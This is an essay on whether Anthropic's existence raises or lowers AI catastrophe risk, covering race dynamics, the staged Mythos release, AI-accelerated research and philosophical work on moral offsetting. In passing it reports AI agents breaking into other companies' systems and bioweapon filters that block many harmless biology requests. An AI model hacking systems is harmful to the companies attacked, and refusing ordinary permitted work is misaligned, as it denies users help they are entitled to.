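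He cautions that imagining a world without Anthropic also requires imagining what all of its staff would be doing instead. He counts the concentration of safety researchers at one company among the arguments that Anthropic does net harm, and thinks it might also make the comparison misleading. Without Anthropic, some of its alignment researchers would probably be at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and others would be in nonprofits or governments, where outsiders might trust them more. Its capability researchers would mostly be working for rivals. Ignoring these alternatives therefore exaggerates both how much safety research the world would lose and how much the race would slow down. It isn't obvious which exaggeration is larger. If OpenAI had kept all these people, it might have had a longer lead and less reason to hurry, or it might have had fewer credible critics.

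Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds a lot of AI safety work, faced a version of this question when he invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. He has since described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He gives three reasons for it. First, well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so without him Anthropic would probably have taken venture capital from the start. Second, greater wealth lets him give more away. Third, the world needs his donations more if AI progresses quickly, which is also when his shares do well.

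Tallinn does not claim to know that the investment was good. He complains that when he and his advisers discuss grants, they are repeatedly unsure whether a project helps or harms. A world in which he had declined to invest doesn't seem obviously better to him, but he accepts that the difference may not have appeared yet.

Tallinn's argument about venture capital is a good reason to think that his money changed little, but it applies less well to his reputation. He admits that he hesitated because investing would signal approval, and the computer scientist Wei Dai turned down the same opportunity largely for that reason. The argument from fast progress supports the investment as a hedge, since he will have money for safety when people most need it, but it doesn't show that investing reduces the danger. Tallinn also concedes that his critics have a point if an investor should choose as though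 choosing for everyone who reasons in the same way. If every safety-minded investor expects others to provide the money, some of those others are safety-minded investors with the same expectation.

### Do rivals follow Anthropic's example?

Amodei says the race to the top works partly through recruitment. His November 2026 essay, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic. Amodei reports that after a few people have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but wonders whether some candidates name a practice to seem like a good cultural fit. Even if they do, a rival that believes them has the same reason to copy the practice.

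Safety frameworks are the most familiar example. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own frameworks.

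The dates fit Amodei's account, but others were also pushing for these policies. METR, then called ARC Evals, had worked on the idea and was promoting it to the labs. Before the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked the leading companies to set out their policies on scaling responsibly, which gave OpenAI and Google a reason to write something regardless of Anthropic. Anthropic showed that a company could adopt such a policy and stay in business. It probably made the frameworks appear sooner and influenced what they looked like, but some would very likely have appeared without it. It is less clear how much they reduced risk, since a framework helps only if it changes what a company does, and Anthropic has since loosened its own.

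In September 2026 OpenAI followed Anthropic much faster. Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company and check what it does. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman soon announced OpenAI would let them in too. Altman was also under pressure because AI agents had been breaking into other companies' systems that summer and the public was alarmed. But he was copying a specific and intrusive measure that his main competitor had just adopted, as the theory predicts.

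The measure still depends on how much access evaluators get. According to Mother Jones, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up its research, and the company then redacted the most important evidence from their report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research. That may well be true, and it would even be a safety reason for keeping the material secret. But if rivals copy this practice, evaluators will see a good deal that they cannot share.

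Biological safeguards are a counterexample to the theory that competition spreads safety precautions. In October 2026 Amodei replied to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had listed ways Anthropic seemed to be racing. In the reply, which Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei says that Anthropic's filters against bioweapons block so many harmless requests that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes win customers by advertising looser filters. Competition seems to spread precautions that recruits and customers like, or at least don't notice. When a precaution makes the product worse, companies gain an advantage by leaving it out, and it takes a law to make them all adopt it.

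Anthropic has also influenced laws. Amodei says it played a key part in SB 53, the California law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, and that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Its record on other bills is less impressive. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to weaken an earlier bill, SB 1047, by removing the state's power to enforce safety rules before any harm had happened. In 2026 it shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would have overridden much state law, and Mowshowitz did not think the draft was clearly better than passing nothing.

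### The delayed release of Mythos

Amodei's best example of a sacrifice is the staged release of Mythos. Anthropic had the first Mythos-class models in February 2026, but they were so good at finding ways into computer systems that it offered them only to a limited group of partners working on cyberdefence. It released them generally in June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei says that many companies secured their systems in the meantime, and that selling the models to everyone from the start would have been much more profitable.

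This is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, although the only estimate of the amount is Amodei's own. It is also the best argument for being in the lead, because Anthropic's caution would have protected hardly anyone if a rival had released an equally capable model in March.

It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's net effect. Amodei is comparing what happened with Anthropic building Mythos and releasing it immediately, and the company clearly did better than that. Without Anthropic, somebody else would have had to build the first model of this kind. If OpenAI would have done so by the spring and sold it to everyone, Anthropic's being first gave the world several months of protection. If nobody else would have managed it until the following year, Anthropic protected companies against a danger it had itself brought forward.

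Keeping a model from customers does not necessarily slow down AI. A lab can use an unreleased model in its own research, which helps produce the next model, so the delay may reduce the lab's sales without slowing its progress much.

### Has Anthropic sped up AI?

Critics usually begin with the work that Anthropic's founders did on GPT-3 at OpenAI, before they started the company. GPT-3 had about 1,500 times as many parameters as the first GPT, which OpenAI had released only two years earlier. Carlsmith accepts that Amodei's work on the early GPT models sped up the growth of AI capabilities. Google had invented the type of network that GPT uses, but it was slow to invest in language models on the same scale and treated them as an emergency only after ChatGPT came out. That makes it harder to argue that someone else was about to do the same thing.

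However, an estimate of Anthropic's net effect should exclude GPT-3, which would exist even if Amodei and his colleagues had stayed at OpenAI in 2021 or retired. Their work on GPT-3, like the work some of them did on RLHF, is better evidence about their judgment than about Anthropic's effect. They had already decided once to scale up models quickly because they thought others would do it anyway, and the result was a much bigger race.

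Anthropic's founders were more hesitant for a time once they had their own company. Anthropic has said it had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Carlsmith treats Anthropic's early restraint as genuine because it was costly. He also finds some evidence that early investors thought the company had committed to not pushing the frontier.

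Other people shared those investors' impression, so there was an argument when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and its largest version beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on many standard tests. People disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken its word and whether the release would make OpenAI less careful. If OpenAI responded by releasing its next model three months sooner, it would have to spend less time on product design or safety testing, because it could hardly cut the training and still beat Claude 3. Less safety testing was unlikely to be disastrous with models as weak as those of 2024, but it could become a habit.

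There is little sign that Claude 3 led OpenAI to release models sooner. OpenAI released GPT-4o two months later, but it must have done most of the work before it saw Claude 3, and GPT-5 did not come out until August 2025. OpenAI also already faced competition from Google, whose Gemini Ultra had reached about the level of GPT-4. The critics were right that Anthropic had moved to the frontier, but Claude 3 on its own probably didn't speed up AI development much.

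It would be harder to excuse Anthropic in this way now, since Alberto regards it and OpenAI as the two companies that dominate the frontier. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, former employee Shaya Zarkesh (2026) says that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to think that pushing towards recursive self-improvement was desirable. Zarkesh joined only in October 2024 and so did not see the early years from inside, but the public record fits this account.

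The most direct evidence of acceleration concerns the use of Claude to do AI research. METR's researchers concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. They thought most of the increase probably came from AI doing research on AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes the change as clearest in the models that Anthropic had not released. From public models alone, someone could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump with Mythos.

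If this is right, safety researchers have about half as long to study each generation of models as they used to. Calvin adds that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic, and that the company has made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power. Amodei replies that these are ordinary business and began before he called for a slower pace in September. That is a fair answer to a charge of hypocrisy, but ordinary business affects the total risk as much as any other kind does.

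None of this shows how fast AI would be moving without Anthropic. OpenAI uses its own models for research and is level with Anthropic or close behind, so removing Anthropic might not delay the first dangerous system much. But it would remove the competitor OpenAI has most reason to fear, so Anthropic probably does more harm at present by putting pressure on its rivals than by making discoveries first.

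### Two researchers who left

Jacob Coxon worked on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned in September. Fortune (2026) quotes his post saying that the developers of AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. Anthropic's head of alignment shared the post and confirmed that they do believe AI could kill people on that scale. Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested. Because he gave up that equity, his warning does not fit the common suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their own value.

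According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon complained that the labs' safety work could not withstand the pressure they are under, though he did not call it fake. He had worked on capabilities at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he was well placed to see that pressure. His account is strong evidence that Anthropic is racing, but weak evidence about its net effect, because he accused both companies equally and OpenAI could have raced just as hard if Anthropic had never existed.

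Zarkesh's letter, published in late November, is about whether Anthropic does more good than harm overall. Zarkesh worked on training Claude to use computers and later led a team that built research infrastructure, then left about three months before writing the letter, partly because of doubts about whether the world was better off with Anthropic in it. In the letter, Zarkesh praises Anthropic's leaders for their sincerity, and the company for publishing valuable alignment research, setting precedents on safety and transparency, and moving a substantial number of capability researchers to safety work.

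Zarkesh nevertheless finds Anthropic's overall impact hard to justify, because the company has pushed the frontier forward and put pressure on OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. It has also helped Chinese developers advance faster through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers. Zarkesh worries even more that Anthropic's hostility to its competitors and to China has made cooperation harder. Amodei would dispute some of this. He says that Anthropic works hard to stop distillation and refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, and he defends export controls on chips, arguing that they let democracies negotiate safety agreements from a position of strength.

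Zarkesh doesn't estimate the size of any of these effects, so the letter is better evidence that a well-informed person changed their mind than of how large the effects are. Zarkesh also points out that few people leave Anthropic. Most of those with inside knowledge have apparently decided the company is worth working for, although they are also well paid and surrounded by people who agree with them.

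The most useful part of the letter explains how Anthropic's employees might all be making the same mistake. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely on the grounds that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. The better its employees think of their competitors, the harder it is for them to justify their own work, so they have a reason to go on thinking badly of OpenAI. In the formula, this could make their estimate of *B*, the risk if another company is first, too high. If *B* in the invented example is 20% instead of 30% and everything else stays the same, the risk is 19% with the lab and 18% without it, so a lab that seemed to be helping is doing harm. The employees may therefore be quite accurate about their own company and still be wrong about whether it raises or lowers the risk.

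Competitors can be biased too, and sometimes they really are reckless. Zarkesh argues that OpenAI deserves more trust because it published its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how well they predict text, which labs normally guard closely. OpenAI had no assurance that anyone else would do the same. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch, but concedes that OpenAI may also think that limits based on this measure would suit it. Anthropic at least partly followed OpenAI's example on December 4, when it published its own figures while arguing that the measure is easy to game. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) applies this to the race to the top, arguing that one lab's good example may have little effect on the rest if labs don't trust or talk to one another.

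### What a six-week delay is worth

In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much this would delay dangerous capabilities. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median delay of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

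The figure is small because Anthropic is postponing one training run, not its research. Its researchers can keep improving their methods during those six weeks, and the model they train in January can benefit from what they find. Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capability research. If the company kept doing this while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 14-day wait can have more effect than the six-week postponement because it applies to every new model and interrupts the process by which each one helps build the next.

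The estimate is a useful check on headlines about Anthropic "slowing down". Tech Trenches points out that the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the documents for its stock market listing, and that its commercial products came out as usual that autumn. The delay could still be useful even if the estimate of two to three days is right. Anthropic said it would use the time to improve security and alignment, and if it succeeds, the model will be less dangerous even if it is hardly any later.

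The estimate that six weeks of Anthropic's training time are worth only three days is about one run at a lab that keeps all its researchers, computers and customers. It can't be used to judge how much Anthropic's whole existence has sped up AI. Nobody has modelled AI progress without Anthropic, which would mean removing five years of its research and products and the fear it causes at OpenAI and Google, then deciding where its staff and investors would have gone. The estimate also covers only timing, not Anthropic's effect on standards, laws or who builds the most dangerous systems first.

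A lab may have the most influence through its effect on laws and agreements that slow AI development. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at every frontier company. Lifland's group thinks this is far too little and wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Still, the group estimates that his proposal would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to the models. If Anthropic's lobbying made such a law five percentage points more likely, the average gain would be about three days, as much as the company gained by postponing its own training run. That gain would disappear if Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI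 and China made an agreement five points less likely.

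## Can good work make up for harm done by the same organisation?

Suppose a lab has sped up the AI race and has also produced excellent safety research. Even if the research does enough good to outweigh the harm, as the lab's defenders may claim, it doesn't automatically make up for that harm, since a surgeon who saves two patients does not earn the right to kill a third. Doing good to make up for something bad one has done is called offsetting, and philosophers disagree about whether it ever works. Most of their examples are about meat and air travel, but their distinctions also separate kinds of lab conduct that people tend to lump together.

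### The steak and the donation

In *Can we offset immorality?* (2016), Amanda Askell, a philosopher who later joined Anthropic, imagines someone who thinks it is wrong to eat steak because demand for beef brings more cows into the world to live bad lives. This person could eat the steak and also give an animal charity $50 they would otherwise have spent on sneakers. If the steak does 10 units of expected harm and the donation does 50 units of good, doing both leaves the world 40 units better off than doing neither. If only total harm and benefit matter, it is hard to see how doing both could be worse than simply not eating the steak. The donation wouldn't have to help animals, either. Giving $30 to a charity for humans would be just as good if it also did 50 units of good.

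The obvious objection is that the diner could skip the steak and donate anyway, which would be 50 units better than doing neither. Askell replies that if morality requires the best possible option, the vegetarian who buys the sneakers also acts wrongly. She also doubts that the best option is relevant if the diner would not take it. For example, someone who ought to grade papers tonight, and knows they will fall asleep if they go to the movies first, should stay at home, even though they could do both. Philosophers call this view actualism. The opposing view, possibilism, judges people by everything they could do.

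Askell worries that the same reasoning would permit theft or torture if the offset were large enough. She answers that the worse a wrong is, the less likely it is that committing and offsetting it is someone's best option. A society that accepted such offsets would also be terrible to live in, and people who made a habit of them would probably do more harm than people who tried to be good. She concludes that people may offset trivial wrongs at best. Speeding up a technology that might kill everybody is not trivial, so even this fairly sympathetic account does little to justify a lab's capabilities work.

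Thomas Foerster's *Moral Offsetting* (2019) works out which moral theories allow moral offsetting. His example is Jeff, who eats meat and gives animal charities $200 a year more than he otherwise would.

| What the theory requires | Can the donation make eating meat permissible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The best set of acts one could perform | No | Jeff could donate and avoid meat |
| Whichever act would in fact turn out best | Yes | Without the meat, Jeff would not donate |
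| Enough good from each act | No | The donation doesn't change what eating meat does |
| Enough good over a whole life | Yes | The donation raises the lifetime total |
| Rules that would do most good if people obeyed them | Probably not | A rule to donate and avoid meat would do more good |
| Rules that would do most good if people accepted them | Possibly | People might obey an easier rule more often |
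| Treating nobody merely as a means (Kant) | Arguably not | Treating one person well doesn't change how one treated another |

Foerster separates this from the question of blame. Even if eating meat stays wrong, Jeff might do enough good to be no worse a person overall, depending on his motives. If he donates only to keep his moral record clean, he deserves little praise, because the donation is good because it helps animals. If he cares about the animals even slightly, a very good deed, such as giving a kidney to a stranger, could outweigh the wrong of eating meat. One could likewise think that a lab's founders were wrong to speed up the AI race and still admire them overall for their safety work. They would deserve less admiration if they had published their safety research mainly to look responsible.

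### Repairing the brakes

Many readers thought Foerster was also describing carbon offsets. He replied on his blog, Vacchablogga, in *Carbon offsetting ≠ moral offsetting* (2019), that carbon offsets work differently, and compared them to repairing a car. It is wrong to drive a car with faulty brakes, but fine once someone has fixed them, because the repair stops the driving from being harmful rather than producing a benefit that outweighs the harm.

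Much of a lab's safety work reduces dangers that its own models create. The lab filters out requests for help with bioweapons, guards the model against theft and trains it not to deceive people. Anthropic was doing this kind of work when it delayed the general release of Mythos to add safeguards. If a safeguard really works, the lab needs no further good deed to justify the release, at least as far as that danger is concerned. But the safeguard doesn't make up for other harm the lab does, just as fixing a car's brakes doesn't make up for running a red light.

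When a lab only partly repairs a danger it has created, some of the danger remains. Safeguards on a lab's own models do not reduce the pressure it puts on rivals to move faster. If that pressure is the main harm Anthropic does at present, its safeguards mostly address a different problem.

In *Offsetting Harm* (2021), Michael Deigan doubts that even carbon offsets work like brake repair. He imagines a machine about to give an innocent person an electric shock. The more weight there is on a scale, the more the shock will hurt, and the scale already holds seven pounds. A bystander who wants a blue weight puts a red one-pound weight on the scale and takes a blue one off. The victim is no worse off, and the bystander seems to have done nothing wrong. But the red weight still makes the shock worse, so taking off the blue one did not prevent the red one's effect. Similarly, planting trees doesn't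 stop a particular flight's carbon from warming the planet.

Deigan therefore wants to replace the usual rule against doing harm with a rule that people must not let their total contribution to a harm be positive. The bystander may add a pound to the scale if they also take off at least a pound. However, only contributions to the same harm can offset each other, and the rule is strict about what counts as the same harm. Suppose the bystander stops the machine's owner from shocking the victim and then gives the victim an identical shock. The victim is no worse off, but the bystander has clearly done wrong, because they are wholly responsible for a new harm and preventing another one doesn't make it smaller. The bystander also may not make the shock longer in return for making it weaker, unless the victim agrees.

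The harm in Deigan's examples is certain and the harm from AI is a risk, but the rule can be extended to cover risks. Haste in the AI industry resembles the weight on the scale, because many companies add to it and the danger grows with the total. A lab that added some haste, and then won a law that removed at least as much, might satisfy Deigan's rule. But as with the second shock, the lab could not excuse a disaster caused by its own model by saying that it had prevented an equally bad one at a rival. This is a problem for anyone who argues that somebody will build dangerous AI, so it had better be us. If replacing a worse builder is justified, it must be for some reason other than one harm offsetting the other.

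### Removing a risk and forestalling one

Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity's *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?* (2022) defends some offsets by looking at risk instead of harm. In its main example, boat motors on a river leak a toxin that endangers a town downstream. Meg goes boating too, but runs an extractor that takes out as much toxin as her boat puts in. Nobody downstream is in more danger than if she had stayed at home, so Barry and Cullity think she imposes no risk on them. They call this kind of offsetting sequestering, and distinguish it from forestalling, which means stopping somebody else from adding to the risk.

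In *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* (2024), Brian Berkey sets out Barry and Cullity's case against forestalling before criticising it. In their example, a man pays his neighbour Ned to cancel a boat trip and then goes boating himself. The river is no dirtier than if he had done nothing, but Barry and Cullity think he has acted wrongly, because he has just taken Ned's place. They judge him against what would have happened if neither man had gone boating. They also give no credit for cleaning the river if he already had a duty to do it, so if the town has paid him to clean it, that work can't make up for his boating. For the same reason, a lab can't offset harm by publishing a safety framework that California law requires, or by keeping a promise.

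Research that makes rivals' models safer is mostly forestalling. If Anthropic publishes a way to detect deception and OpenAI uses it on its next model, that model will be less dangerous than it would have been. On Barry and Cullity's view, this does not cancel any of the risk from Anthropic's own models. Fixing a rival's model that is already in use would be closer to removal, like taking out toxin that other boats have left behind. But it would be strange to give the lab credit for a fix made the day after the rival's release and none for the same fix made the day before.

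Berkey's main objection also starts from what people downstream would want. Suppose the river already contains 1,000 units of toxin, and the man's trip and Ned's would each add 100. The man can remove toxin for a dollar a unit, and Ned will stay at home if paid $50.

| What the man does before boating | Cost | Toxin afterwards | Barry and Cullity's view | Berkey's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes 100 units | $100 | 1,100 units | Permissible | Wrong, because he could do more for the same money |
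| Pays Ned to stay at home | $50 | 1,100 units | Wrong | Wrong, because he has spent too little |
| Pays Ned and removes 50 units | $100 | 1,050 units | Wrong | Permissible |

The town would prefer the last option, but Barry and Cullity's view forbids it and allows the first. Berkey thinks the real objection to paying off Ned is that it lets the man profit from Ned's bad intentions. Berkey's rule is that people must spend at least what it would cost to remove their own risk, on whatever mix of removal and forestalling reduces the danger most. If nobody has invented an extractor, they must not go boating.

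Berkey's rule fits AI labs better. The more careless a lab's rivals are, the more good it can do by publishing one inexpensive paper, but under his rule the lab can't claim on that basis alone to have offset its own harm. It first has to ask what it would cost to make its own models safe. It could estimate this for a bioweapons filter. But the most serious risk comes from systems much more capable than their developers, and nobody yet knows how to make those reliably safe at any price. Under Berkey's rule, no amount of help to rivals would therefore entitle a lab to build such a system.

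A lab could hope to find the solution later, but late offsets leave people exposed in the meantime. Barry and Cullity think this matters little for carbon. They start from an estimate that one person's lifetime emissions shorten other people's lives by about six months in total. Because carbon dioxide does its damage over more than a thousand years, offsetting it a year late leaves only about a thousandth of that harm, or four hours. A dangerous AI system, however, could do most of its damage in the first year.

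### Do the same people bear the risk and get the benefit?

Meg's neighbour Greg goes boating on her river but runs his extractor in a different one. The total amount of toxin stays the same, but Greg has put the people on Meg's river in more danger. Barry and Cullity doubt that he can justify this by helping people on the other river.

H. Orri Stefánsson argues in *Should I offset or should I do more good?* that people who offset their carbon emissions are like Greg. Small changes in the atmosphere can alter where storms and droughts happen, so the people harmed by a flight will probably not be the ones protected by the trees planted to offset it. The duty not to harm is owed to each person separately, so mending Beatrice's bike doesn't make up for breaking Abel's window.

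Barry and Cullity answer with the example of a lottery that decides who suffers a harm. Shaking the bag before the draw will probably change who loses, but it doesn't raise anyone's chance of losing. Likewise, if nobody can foresee whom the flight will harm and whom the trees will protect, flying and planting enough trees at the right time makes nobody's prospects worse. The relevant chances are those supported by evidence people can reasonably be expected to know.

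Labs are better placed than Greg in this respect, because human extinction would kill everyone, so research that reduces the risk protects the same people whom the lab has endangered. This is less true of smaller harms. OpenAI's safety papers did not compensate the companies that its agents hacked into, for example. Many of the promised benefits of AI will also reach people unequally. Someone with a fatal disease may gain a great deal if AI produces a cure five years sooner, while a healthy child gains much less for the same extra risk. Faster progress could improve people's prospects on average and still make that child's worse.

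A lab also needs evidence that it has reduced risk as much as it has increased it. Well-informed people disagree about whether Anthropic has raised or lowered total risk, so the company can't meet this standard through sincere optimism alone.

Scott Hill, in *No Special Morality for Carbon Emitting*, thinks that even Meg acts wrongly. He imagines a gun with a switch that dissolves other people's bullets. Someone who wants to see how it works fires into a crowd with the switch on, and for every person they kill, the switch saves another. The number of deaths is the same as if they had stayed at home, but what they did is plainly wrong. Hill argues that they should have turned on the switch without firing, just as Meg should have run her extractor without going boating.

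Barry and Cullity could reply that saving people by flipping a switch is so easy that the shooter had a duty to do it anyway, so it earns no credit. But Meg's extractor also works at the flip of a switch, so she would lose her credit too. This is a serious problem for their account, and it suggests that easy good deeds are poor offsets. If a lab can protect many people with little sacrifice, it should do so whether or not it has any harm to make up for.

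### Donations and lobbying

A lab that donates money is offsetting in the full sense, because it leaves the harm in place and does good elsewhere. John, Askell and Wilkinson, in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, distinguish offsetting from other ways of making amends with an example in which Hiroki drops a brick above Gemma's foot. If he catches the brick in time, he prevents the harm. If it hits her and he pays her hospital bills, he compensates her. He could instead offset the harm by giving money to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet, or to UNICEF. Funding independent safety research resembles giving to the bricklayers' charity, and funding vaccines resembles giving to UNICEF.

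John and colleagues argue that an offset which helps people other than the victims never makes a wrong act permissible. If a gift could offset some small wrong, it seems arbitrary to deny that a larger gift could offset a slightly worse one. Repeating this step all the way up to murder would permit an arsonist to burn down a house with a family of six inside, as long as the arsonist paid for enough fire safety in poor countries. So either a large enough gift can offset any wrong, or there is an implausibly sharp line between wrongs that can be offset and wrongs that can't, or such offsets don't work at all. John and colleagues choose the last answer, which is stricter than Askell's own view in 2016.

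Arguments by small steps deserve some suspicion, because a similar argument seems to prove that nobody ever goes bald. The line between wrongs one can offset and wrongs one can't might be blurred. Still, anyone who allows some of these offsets should explain roughly where the line falls and why.

Stefánsson concludes that if donations can't cancel a harm, people should give wherever they will do the most good. He estimates that the $6,000 it might take to offset an American's lifetime emissions would save at most seven years of life in total, while the same money given to a malaria charity would be expected to save one or two lives. Dan Baras, in *Carbon Offsetting* (2024), is inclined to think that people have a stronger duty to reduce a problem they helped to cause. Both views may imply that an AI lab should work on safety, because it has added to the danger and is unusually well equipped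 to reduce it.

Lobbying can come closer to a real offset than donating does. A law that slows every lab reduces the haste the lab added to and protects the same people. But two problems that Baras finds with carbon schemes also affect lobbying. The good might have happened anyway, as when someone pays for a wind farm that a local authority was about to build. Or the harm might move, as when loggers kept out of one forest cut down another. A lab deserves little credit for a law that would have passed without it, or for one that sends the most dangerous work abroad. Any lobbying it does to weaken such laws, such as Anthropic's attempt to weaken SB 1047, counts against it.

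### Can a lab offset a broken rule?

Scott Alexander, who made the fossil fuel comparison, proposed in a reply to Askell on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, that "you can offset axiology, but not morality." Axiology is the study of which outcomes are good. By morality he means, roughly, the rules that allow people to live together and trust one another. A power plant that emits a million tons of carbon a year makes the world worse but breaks no such rule, so its owner can make up for it by preventing 1.1 million tons of emissions elsewhere. Spitting in a stranger's face does far less damage but breaks a rule, so giving money to an anti-spitting fund doesn't make it all right.

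On this view, a lab can offset the harm of bringing dangerous AI forward by a few weeks, but not the harm of deceiving a regulator, however good its research is. The part about deception seems right, because publishing a paper on interpretability doesn't address the regulator's complaint.

It is harder to accept that, because speeding up AI breaks no rule, a lab can offset the far greater harm this causes. Alexander's view depends heavily on which rules people happen to have. He says that eating meat breaks no rule because nobody expects people to abstain, though he admits that it might betray activists who are trying to establish one. By that reasoning, a slave owner in a society that accepted slavery could have paid to offset the wrong. We may lack a settled rule against building dangerous AI mainly because nobody was able to build it until recently.

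John and colleagues' argument creates another difficulty for Alexander. If it would be wrong to run the power plant without an offset, he has to accept that a gift can make a wrong act permissible, and explain why it can't do the same for slightly worse acts. If running the plant was never wrong, the owner didn't need the offset. Alexander could say that running the plant makes the world worse without being wrong, and that the offset makes up for this, but then he hasn't shown that good work can excuse a wrong.

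Risk makes this harder, because risky acts can fall between the two categories. John and colleagues imagine a series of acts, each probably harmless but more likely than the last to kill someone. Building powerful AI is like this. The lab may have broken no rule if all goes well, but it may have killed a great many people if it goes badly. It isn't clear at what level of risk a disappointing result becomes a breach of morality.

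Alexander also makes an exception for enormous benefits. He would break a promise to a friend to cure all cancer forever. AI companies talk about benefits of that size, so the exception could easily cover most of what they do. But he reserves it for benefits that obviously outweigh any possible downside, and advises caution about anything less. A lab that can't show whether it has made the world safer falls far short of that standard.

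### Could the lab have done the good without the harm?

All of this assumes that the good and the harm are separate acts. Under Foerster's definition, a good deed offsets a bad one only if it was possible to do the good deed without the bad one. He contrasts Jeff's donation with a rescue in which the only way to reach five people in danger is to step on someone's foot. The rescue doesn't count as an offset, because stepping on the foot was necessary to carry it out, and that necessity justifies the harm.

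Anthropic can reply that much of its good work is like the rescue, since by its account useful safety research needs frontier models and products to pay for them. It could not have arranged a cautious release of Mythos without having Mythos, and rivals would probably take less notice of its example if it were a small research institute. John and colleagues briefly consider cases where someone can afford an offset only because of the harmful act, such as a business trip that produces both emissions and a large income. They doubt that this is really offsetting and think the person is choosing the lesser evil.

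That is a better defence for a lab than offsetting, but the lab has to show that each benefit depended on the harm. Safety researchers need access to a frontier model, but they don't always have to work for the company that built it. METR's researchers, for example, worked inside Anthropic, although the company controlled what they could publish. A lab can also easily publish work it has already done, or support a strong law, without racing. The delayed release of Mythos did depend on building the model, but the delay mainly protected people from a risk the lab had created by building it.

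The lab also has to explain why it couldn't have paid for the good work in some other way. Askell's actualism could help it here, since on that view what matters is what would really have happened. If investors will not fund safety research without a product to sell, the constraint is outside the lab's control. But if its leaders could have raised the money for a nonprofit and preferred to run a frontier company, they are using their own preference as an excuse, as Jeff does when he says that he would not have donated if he had given up meat.

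Even if the good a lab does requires some harm, it rarely requires all the harm the lab does. A rescuer may step on someone's foot if the rescue requires it, but may not stamp on it or take the person's wallet. Similarly, if Anthropic needs to be near the frontier, that doesn't justify trying to get ahead or helping to weaken a safety bill. Baras adds that taking part in a harmful scheme counts against someone even if their net effect is zero. He thinks it is worse to put toxin in drinking water and take the same amount out than to leave the water alone, though he would accept some involvement in return for a significant reduction in the total harm. So a lab that defends its work as the lesser evil has to do more than offset the harm it causes.

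## Is it wrong to build dangerous AI even if doing so lowers total risk?

A lab that calls its work the lesser evil wants people to judge it by its effect on total risk. Some critics reject that standard because they believe in a moral constraint against building dangerous AI, a rule that holds even when breaking it would bring about somewhat better results. On their view, a company that builds AI capable of killing everyone exposes eight billion people to a risk of death without their consent, and no amount of good research or lobbying makes that permissible.

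A lab that lowers total risk can still be accused of doing wrong by building dangerous AI. In the invented example used earlier, the lab cut the risk of catastrophe from 28% to 27%. But it had a 20% chance of building AGI first, and a 15% risk of catastrophe if it did, so there was a 3% chance that its own system would kill everybody. The lab's defenders emphasize the one-percentage-point reduction in total risk, while its critics emphasize the 3% chance that the lab itself would cause the catastrophe.

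### Should a less dangerous killer still stop?

The AI safety campaigner Mikhail Samin told Anthropic's employees, in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* on LessWrong, that helping the company reach the frontier did more harm than good. In 2025 his note drew a long argument among several people. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, thought the work would be wrong even if the consequences looked better. He wrote that if someone is killing him and his friends because they think it is better than letting somebody else do it, he will still ask them to stop. He wanted no lab to build the technology, so he did not single out Anthropic.

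Neel Nanda, who was leading an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that this misstated Anthropic's reasons. He said the company doesn't intend to kill anyone. It claims that being at the frontier lets it get regulation passed, set an example and do research, all of which make everybody's death less likely, and not merely that it would be a gentler killer than its rivals. Nanda did not vouch for Anthropic's conduct, and he disagreed with some of its policy positions. He was defending the general idea that someone might be right to build a dangerous system if doing so really lowered the chance of extinction.

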